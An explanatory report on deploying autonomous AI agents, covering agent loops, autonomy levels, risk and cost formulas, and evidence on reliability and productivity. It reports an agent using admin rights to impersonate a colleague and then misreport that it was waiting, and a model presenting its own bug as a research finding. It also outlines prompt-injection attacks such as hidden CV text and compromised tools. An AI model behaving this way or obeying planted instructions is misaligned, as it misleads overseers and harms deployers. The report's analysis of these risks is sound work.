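# Weighing the Risks and Benefits of Deploying Autonomous AI Agents

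## What an AI agent is and what a deployer decides

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. While a chatbot leaves a person to act on its answer, an agent can file a claim, change a database or send money itself. This saves the person time, but a mistake may take effect before anyone sees it. Organisations already use agents to write software, answer customers and automate office work. Anyone who deploys an agent has to estimate how much benefit it will bring, how often it will go wrong and how much harm that will do. They also decide what the agent can access and who monitors it, and those decisions affect all three estimates.

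The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations deploying agents. Most agents plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user has set.

### How an agent works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) an employee who comes back from a business trip with a phone full of receipts and asks an agent to submit them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop an agent runs to carry out such a task. It focuses on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but Bolin says every agent has the same loop at its core.

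The software around the model first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. The prompt contains standing instructions (Anthropic's examples are to flag anything over a hundred dollars and never to submit without the user's confirmation), a list of the available tools, and the employee's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is one use of a tool, such as opening a photo or submitting a claim. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message without requesting a tool call.

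The agent works through the receipts in this way. It reads the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, a case nobody wrote a step for. The flag enters the prompt like any other result, and the agent may ask the employee whether it can fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the employee agrees, the agent reads the policy, revises its plan and carries on.

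The model only outputs text. Ordinary software acts on that text to operate the expense system, so this software is where a company can block a request, hold it for approval or record it. Engineers call this software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the term for all the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and has effects outside itself.

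Agents also need memory. In Codex, the model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the full history each time. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the history can grow too long for the model. The harness then replaces it with a shorter version. Other agents store information between sessions, which helps them serve returning customers but also means they hold personal data for longer.

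An agent receives tool results and instructions in the same prompt, so an outsider can attack it by hiding instructions in material it reads. This is called prompt injection. For example, someone can add a line of invisible text to a CV to instruct a recruitment system to approve the candidate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to the language model itself, which predicts the next piece of text from everything before it and enforces no boundary between instructions and data.

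### Action space and autonomy

Two agents with the same model can differ greatly in what they are able to do and in how closely someone directs them. IMDA treats these as separate properties, action space and autonomy. An agent's action space is the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do. It depends on whether the agent works in a sealed test environment, in the organisation's own systems or on outside services, and on whether it can only read data or can also change it. An agent that operates a computer through the screen, clicking and typing as a person would, has a very large action space even though it has only one tool. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps without a person directing or approving them. It depends on whether the instructions set out a detailed procedure or leave the method open, and on how often a person steps in.

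IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes independently |
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files and needs approval to read a particular one; cannot change files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |

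Both agents in the right-hand column could damage a company's code. With the more autonomous one, a person may learn of the damage only afterwards. The opposite corner cases exist too. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs continuously in the background with no supervision. It has a great deal of autonomy and almost no action space. (They call the latter "agency", and other writers call it "authority".)

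Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the role left to the user, and they treat the grade as the designer's choice. They imagine giving the same agent the same request while changing only the user's role. The agent has a web browser, a document editor and the ability to run code, and the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

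As an *operator*, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on demand and completes lines of code. A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent, which drafts a plan for the user to edit. The user does the data analysis and leaves the reading to the agent, but can take over the agent's part at any moment. A *consultant* gives direction while the agent plans and does the work. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off, for instance when a database requires a password. An *observer* receives the finished report and can read the activity log, but can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

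These are sketches that Feng and colleagues did not test on users. They doubt that the observer role is often wise, because small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to catch them. Their exceptions include a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and material so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

One agent often spans several of these roles. Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a person can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends. An overall rating of the agent's autonomy would therefore average quite different settings for different actions.

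### The deployer and the other parties

The deployer is the organisation or person who puts an agent into use and decides what it can access and how it is supervised. In the expense example, the employer is the deployer and the employee is the user. Anthropic is both the model developer, which trains the language model, and the agent provider, which builds the product around it. In other cases these are often separate companies, and other suppliers may provide the platform or individual tools. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff using a model bought from another company is both the provider and the deployer.

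An agent also affects people who did not choose to deal with one, such as a job applicant whose CV it scores or a supplier whose payment it misdirects. They have no say in the agent's settings and often no way of knowing that an agent was involved.

A deployer that buys an agent usually cannot alter the model and may know little about how the product works. The deployer still decides which accounts to connect and which actions to permit. IMDA holds deployers accountable for their agents' actions even when other firms supplied the parts.

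### Risk before and after safeguards

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, calculates risk exposure by multiplying the likelihood that something goes wrong by the impact if it does. If one task in a thousand fails and each failure costs $10,000, the exposure is $10 per task. An agent that fails one time in ten at a cost of $100 has the same exposure, although a small firm might easily absorb the $100 failures but not survive a month with several $10,000 ones. NIST also counts the failure to pursue an opportunity as a risk, so a decision not to deploy a useful agent belongs in the same calculation.

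Inherent risk is the risk of a use before any safeguards. NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* defines it as the risk an organisation faces when management has taken no specific action to change its severity. Residual risk, defined in NIST's *residual risk* entry, is what remains once safeguards are in place. The two can be hard to separate for agents, because a missing tool can look like either a safeguard or part of the job description. A workable rule is to treat the risk of the task and its essential tools as inherent, and to count spending caps, approvals and filters as safeguards.

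Some risk will always remain. David C expects even well-designed systems to carry some risk of prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### The choices behind a deployment

A deployer can usually approve an agent with limits, such as fewer tools, read-only permissions, a person's sign-off on certain actions, or a rollout to one department before the rest. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends a written authorisation for each use, which sorts the agent's possible actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The same product gets a separate authorisation in each workflow, because its risk depends on the systems it connects to and the actions it can take there.

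When Dayos, a Singapore automation company, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent, it scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, the agent now handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer (password resets, access requests and status inquiries), and a reviewer audits a selection afterwards. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells the platform, and the case study reports a saving on licences but no error rate, so it shows how to divide up the work but not how well the agent does it. Letting the agent reset passwords without prior approval is also debatable,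 because staff can easily reverse a reset granted to an impostor, but the impostor may already have used the account.

The deployer also decides at what scale to use an agent. An agent that misreads a refund policy repeats the mistake on every similar request until someone notices, while a clerk's misreading affects only the customers that clerk serves. The World Economic Forum adds that many agents in one organisation may share the same model, so a single flaw can affect them all.

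A deployer can also get the work done without an agent. The World Economic Forum's test for using one is whether success can be defined without specifying every step. If someone can write down all the steps in advance, ordinary software will do the job more predictably. A person may be better where cases are few and errors are serious. Some work need not be done at all, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to consider cutting low-value processes before automating them.

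### Three example agents

Three invented agents at the same imaginary company make these choices concrete.

Agent A summarises internal meetings. It reads the transcript, writes up the decisions and the tasks assigned, and posts the summary to the attendees. It receives nothing from outside the company and cannot change any other records. The company could let A post directly or have the chair check the summary first. The obvious alternative to using A is to have a colleague take minutes.

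Agent B handles customer refunds. It reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, checks the case against the refund policy, and pays or refuses the refund. Customers write part of what B reads, and some will try to persuade it to pay refunds they are not due. The company could let B settle small claims and pass larger ones to staff. For the simplest cases, such as an unopened item returned on time, a fixed rule in the company's existing software would be enough.

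Agent C pays supplier invoices. It takes them from a mailbox that anyone outside the company can write to, matches them to purchase orders in the accounts system and sends payments from the company's bank account. The company could limit C to paying suppliers whose bank details its staff have already checked, or have it prepare payments for a person to release. Accounting software can match invoices by fixed rules when they arrive in a standard format, so C adds value by handling invoices in other formats.

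Official advice differs on an agent like C. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading excludes C. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval, which could allow C under supervision. The cyber agencies describe a scenario close to C, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges through it, then changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts because the activity appears in the logs as a trusted agent's usual work.

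## Why the same features make agents useful and risky

An agent is useful because it can read a company's information, act in its systems and keep working without a person. The same access lets a mistake or an attacker do damage, so the most useful agents may also be the riskiest. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, concluding that risks to people rise with an agent's autonomy. They gathered claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, sorted them by the value at stake (privacy, efficiency, safety and eleven others), and considered how each changes as people give up control. They reached their conclusion by reasoning and did not measure whether risk rises with autonomy. They also acknowledge that some benefits, such as efficiency, can rise with it.

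### What each feature adds

Access to private data lets an agent tailor its help to a particular case. Agent B, which handles refunds, cannot judge a claim without seeing the customer's order. But an agent can disclose whatever it has read, and its access is often wider than its task requires. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises one patient's cardiology history. Connections to health record systems typically grant broad access, so the agent may also be able to open the rest of that patient's record and other patients' records.

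The power to change systems saves a further step. If Agent B could only recommend refunds, a member of staff would still have to pay them. But that person might also notice an error, and some errors are permanent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a company can reset a test database but cannot unsend a message. If a brief network fault loses the confirmation of a payment, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through, and trying again may pay the supplier twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

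A wide range of tools lets an agent handle cases nobody planned for, such as the hotel bill that exceeded the nightly cap. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,000 tools published for agents, separates narrow tools from general ones. Narrow tools include one that searches Ticketmaster, which changes nothing, and one that sends cryptocurrency, which can lose money. A general tool that operates a whole computer by mouse clicks can do almost anything its user can, so nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that such an agent can delete files or spend money on a stored card without setting off any warning, because it has the same control as the user.

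Much office work begins with material from outside the organization, such as an invoice, a complaint or a web page. An agent must read this material to do more than internal jobs like Agent A's meeting summaries, but reading it may expose the agent to false information or a hidden instruction.

When an agent can run unsupervised for a long time, a person can hand over a whole job and do something else. But an early mistake can also spread into later work before anyone checks the work.

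Scale multiplies both the benefit and the harm. Once an agent works, a company can run it on ten thousand cases with little more effort than on ten. Coding agents have already spread this way. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. But if an agent fails in one case in a thousand, a trial of 50 cases would miss the fault about 95% of the time, and the company would then see about ten failures in ten thousand cases.

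### The lethal trifecta

Some of these features are far more dangerous together than apart. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into stealing data. The agent reads the attacker's instruction in a web page or an email, collects the private data and sends it to the attacker.

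Removing any one of these three features stops the theft. An agent with no private data has nothing to leak, one that reads only trusted material never receives the instruction, and one with no outside channel cannot send the data out. Removing every outside channel is harder than it sounds because, according to Willison, loading an image from a website or giving the user a link to click can also serve as one.

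All three are ordinary things to want from an agent. An email assistant that can read the inbox and send replies has them all, since anyone can write to it. Agent B has them too if it answers customers directly. Willison describes a GitHub connection that combined them in a single tool, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. In the few weeks before the post, researchers had also reported similar weaknesses in products from Microsoft and GitLab. The vendors fixed nearly all such cases, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. But a vendor cannot do this for customers who combine tools from several suppliers, and Willison advises those customers to avoid combining the three features at all. For an email assistant, that would mean giving up much of what makes it useful.

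Newer models resist hidden instructions much better than Willison's warning implies. In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on twelve models 181 tasks with an instruction hidden in a file, email, web page or other material. When a template presented the instruction as important, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced no unsafe outcomes, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced them in 39% of tasks. The templates were fixed, but a determined attacker would keep trying new ones. The same models did far worse when disguised malicious code was placed inside an add-on the agent used, producing unsafe outcomes 62% of the time on average. Li and colleagues note that an attacker needs to plant an instruction only once on a page to reach every agent that later reads it, so even a low success rate matters at scale.

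The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent that reads outside content and has the power to act can do serious harm without leaking any private data. Agent C, for example, pays supplier invoices and reads a mailbox open to outsiders, so the company could lose money to a false invoice.

### How errors compound over a long run

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of completing a 50-step task without an error, if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. In general, the chance is *p*^*N*, where *p* is the reliability per step and *N* is the number of steps. At 99% reliability per step, the chance drops below half at 69 steps. Raising reliability to 99.9% raises the chance for 50 steps to about 95%, so a small gain per step makes a large difference over a long task.

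Wang and colleagues treat this formula as only a baseline because real agents can recover from errors, and one error can make the next more likely. They illustrate the value of recovery with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why noticing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them.

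Agents have often been poor at noticing mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An AI model labelled the runs. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed.

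Errors also make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for an older coding agent built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap may reflect harder tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for one model, Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long. If errors were independent, the second figure would be about 33%. However, the average across all ten models in that paper fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, when the same calculation would give about 34%. Averaging strong and weak models explains some of this difference, but assuming independent errors clearly underestimates how some models do on long tasks and overestimates others.

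Researchers also disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that the risk is constant for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long. Ord later abandoned this idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the failure rate falls. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the failure rate rises instead, and advises companies to plan for worse results than the half-life formula predicts.

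Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length cannot establish whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and each kind has its own constant failure rate. At greater lengths, the agent fails almost all the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes come from the easy ones. The curve therefore flattens as if the failure rate fell during each task, even though it stayed constant.

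Zhao therefore ran four experiments on two open models, comparing their accuracy on the same first steps when the task was short and when it was twice as long. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time, and the extra material in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that multiplying out an agent's results on short tasks could overestimate how well it will do on long ones.

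### Risk and autonomy in actual use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers the broadest look at whether the agents that companies give the most freedom also do the most dangerous work. Its researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other firms use to build products on Claude. Claude then scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means that it appears to be operating independently. The researchers grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

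| Cluster of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys, disguised as normal features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
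| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that systems are running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most clusters scored low on risk, while autonomy varied widely. Few combined high risk with high autonomy, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests, probably including the key-stealing cluster at the top of the table. So high autonomy often goes with low risk. But companies may grant autonomy mainly where little can go wrong, which would produce the same pattern even if autonomy made every task more dangerous. The study also did not measure how useful the actions were.

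The scores are rough. Claude assigned them by general judgement, without fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic regards them as better for comparing actions than for judging a single one. They also mainly measure how bad a failure would be, while NIST's calculation of risk includes how likely it is. The 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading looks low for an activity that can lose real money, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

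About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit. Only 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible call is higher, because one task can involve many calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, about a third of 50-call tasks would contain at least one.

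All the data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Tasks with many calls, such as repeated file edits, count for more than tasks with few. The analysis left out clusters with too few customers, so a rare and dangerous deployment might not appear.

### Why safer agents are often more useful

*AgentCanary* provides the clearest evidence that safety and usefulness need not conflict. Li and colleagues tested agents against hidden instructions, malicious users, corrupted memory and malicious add-ons, and on ambiguous tasks with no attacker. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded whether each agent had avoided harm, recognised the threat and completed the legitimate task, if there was one. Across the twelve models, those with higher overall security also tended to score higher on task completion, with a correlation of 0.94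 (1 would be perfect).

Some of that match comes from the scoring. The overall security score includes task completion for three of the five kinds of test, and the completion score rewards finishing a task without unsafe actions. But in the published averages, the correlation between task completion and the harm score alone is still about 0.93. Another weakness is that Claude Opus 4.6 was both the grader and one of the twelve models tested, and it came first, though the pattern across the other eleven is still hard to dismiss.

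A more capable model is better at inferring what its user wants, which helps it finish the task and detect instructions that do not belong. The tests on ambiguous tasks suggest that this ability matters even without an attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 caused an unsafe outcome in 20% of them, and the weakest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did so in 62%. Li and colleagues chose these tasks to elicit unsafe shortcuts, so neither figure is a failure rate for everyday work.

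Tallam reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A bank will not let an unrestricted agent make transfers, so such an agent is worth nothing to the bank, however capable it is. The bank may be willing to use the agent if a person must approve each transfer. On this view, safeguards add value by making more uses acceptable. Tallam accepts that too many requests for approval would make an agent less useful, and proposes measuring the share of intended uses that a company can put into operation, but has not yet measured it. The argument is weaker for companies that would have deployed the agent anyway, because a new restriction may only slow their work down.

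These results are consistent with the earlier point that greater access brings greater risk, because Li and colleagues compared different models doing the same tasks with the same tools. A deployer deciding whether to connect an agent to the payment system keeps the same model but changes its access. A better model can make an agent both more useful and less likely to fail, while wider access makes it more useful but also increases the harm it can do. Restricting a model can also make it less useful. When Li and colleagues added a security filter to GLM-5, unsafe outcomes from hidden instructions fell from 9.4% to 5.0%, but task success fell from 96.1% to 85.1%.

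Some invented figures for Agent C show how the two effects combine. Suppose C handles small invoices averaging $500 and sends one payment in a thousand to the wrong account, losing all of it. The expected loss is 50 cents per payment. A better model that makes half as many errors reduces this to 25 cents. Because of this improvement, the company lets C pay larger invoices, averaging $5,000 overall. The expected loss is now $2.50 per payment, five times the original loss, even though the agent is more reliable. This may still be a good decision if C saves enough work on the larger invoices, but the better model has not made the deployment safer.

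### Uses where value and risk come apart

Because model quality and access have different effects, some uses offer a lot of value for little risk. System status checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk in Anthropic's sample. The work is tedious for people, and an agent that can only read and report cannot break anything, although it can miss a fault. Agent A's meeting summaries are similar if they go only to people who attended.

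Software engineering is by far the most common use of agents in Anthropic's data, yet Mitchell and colleagues put agents that create and run new code at the top of their autonomy scale, the level they think nobody should build. Their objection is to code that escapes limits set in advance. Anthropic points out that people can test and review code before releasing it, which makes an agent's mistakes easier to catch. The risk rises when the agent can also release the code, so Tallam would let a coding agent read files and run tests freely but require approval before it deploys anything.

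Other uses carry considerable risk for little gain. Retrieving and displaying patient records scored 4.4 for risk, among the highest in the sample. If staff only need to see a record, they can use an ordinary search screen with a login, without involving a language model that might show the record to the wrong person. An agent is more useful when it has to find and summarise the relevant parts of a long history.

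Unneeded permissions can also make a sensible use risky. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The job required only finding a colleague and sending a message, so the company could have withheld the administrator rights without making the agent less useful. Agent C, by contrast, needs access to the bank account because its job is to pay invoices.

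## Measuring what an agent is worth

Giving Agent C access to the bank account makes sense only if the company gains enough from having an agent pay its invoices. The benefit per task is the value of the successful work, minus the costs of running the agent, checking its work and repairing its mistakes, compared with the best alternative:

benefit per task = (*V* − *R* − *C* − *F*) − *A*

*V* is the average value of the work per task, counting unusable work as zero. *R*, *C* and *F* are the average costs per task of running the agent, checking its work and repairing mistakes. *A* is what the company would gain per task, after costs, from the best alternative, which may be a person, ordinary software or leaving the task undone. Repair means routine correction, such as re-entering an invoice number. A payment to a fraudster belongs with the risks, so including it here would count it twice.

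Suppose, with invented figures, that a clerk who costs $40 an hour takes six minutes to process an invoice, which comes to $4. Agent C costs 30 cents per invoice to run. A clerk also spends two minutes checking each invoice ($1.33) and nine minutes correcting one in ten (60 cents averaged over all invoices). The total is $2.23, so C saves $1.77 per invoice. The value of a paid invoice is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If checking takes five minutes instead, C costs $4.23 per invoice and the company would do better without it.

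The result also depends on what would happen without the agent. The clerk is the right comparison only for invoices that accounting software can't match, since the software may handle the rest for a few cents each. Without Agent A, there would often be no meeting minutes at all. The summary then saves no labour, so the company has to judge what it is worth to the people who attended, which may be very little for many meetings.

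### Why a high test score may save little

A benchmark score is the share of set tasks that an agent completes, or the share of the requirements within them that it meets. Hours saved are how much less time people spend on the same work, and money saved is what the company stops paying. An agent that does well on one of these measures often shows a smaller gain, or none, on the next.

On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best agent scores about 75% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on the regular work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of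 the runs to return no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Finding that kind of mistake may take a reviewer nearly as long as doing the work, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the agent saves 65% of the time.

Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the employee standard. But the benefit can rise sharply once an agent's work is good enough to use as it stands. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making.

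Saving work time benefits a company financially only if it pays for fewer hours or puts the saved time to good use. If Agent A saves twenty people ten minutes a week each, the wage bill stays the same.

### Evidence from software development

The most evidence is about software, partly because coding tools keep detailed records of the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task, and the developers took 19% longer when it was allowed. They mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

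*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes METR's attempt, starting in August 2025, to repeat the original trial with newer tools. METR collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had also been in the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect, because the 95% intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

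METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), supports the suspicion that the figures are too low. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the kind most likely to be missing.

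To avoid the problem, METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it shows how quickly the tools are improving, not how much time AI saves over working without it.

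Faster coding doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses coding, task-tracking and calendar records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of tasks and projects the firms finished did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewers could not keep up with the faster coding. They took longer, left more comments and more often sent code back for revision. These estimates assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths.

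*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together increased saved changes to code by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. Even a release may not be worth much. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers put more apps into the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

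### What OpenAI measured in its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of task made a larger difference than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, so a company that relied on the overall average would badly misjudge how well agents do either job.

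OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not come only from better agents. These tasks are also hard to label. For an earlier report in September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company had an AI system judge whether each task succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed a person to step in at least once. Such work can still be worth having, but any estimate of its value should account for the person's time.

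The running cost was also high. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but another company would pay closer to that amount. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though the question was hypothetical. Other researchers complained to OpenAI's interviewers about "AI slop".

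### Cost per successful task

Because agents fail often and at different rates, the price of one attempt can be misleading. A more useful figure is the cost per successful task:

cost per successful task = (*r* + *c*) / *p*

Here *r* is the cost of running one attempt, *c* is the cost of checking it, and *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. One success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and the company pays for all of them. If running and checking together cost $50, a success costs about $63 at OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring and $200 at its 25% rate for the harder coding. The formula assigns no value to failed work. If staff repair it instead, the company adds the cost of their time and counts the repaired tasks as successes.

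The formula can also help in choosing a model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that the price of Claude Fable 5.2 isn't justified for many tasks. The cost of checking the work can change that judgement. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $10 and succeeds 90% of the time. If checking each attempt costs $2, the cheap model costs $6 per success and the expensive one about $13. If each check costs $20, the expensive model is the better buy, at about $33 per success compared with $42 for the cheap one.

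The Remote Labor Index allows a rough calculation for paid work. It consists of 240 real projects that freelancers had already completed, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether each agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center capped what each agent could spend on a project, and dividing the cap by the success rate gives the most that a success could have cost to run:

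| Model | Success rate | Spending cap per project | Maximum running cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | about $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | about $600 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | about $950 |

The actual costs were probably lower, because the Center set the caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them. For human workers, Scale AI, which helped build the index, gives a median of $200 and about 11.5 hours per project. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives a total of more than $140,000, which works out to an average of roughly $580 per project.

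A client could also let an agent try first and hire a freelancer only if it fails. This saves money if running and checking the attempt cost less than the agent's success rate times the freelancer's fee. At Fable 5's success rate, that limit is about $32 for a $200 project and $92 for a $580 one, assuming the agent succeeds equally often on both. Half an hour of the client's time at $60 an hour would cost $30, nearly the whole limit for the smaller project.

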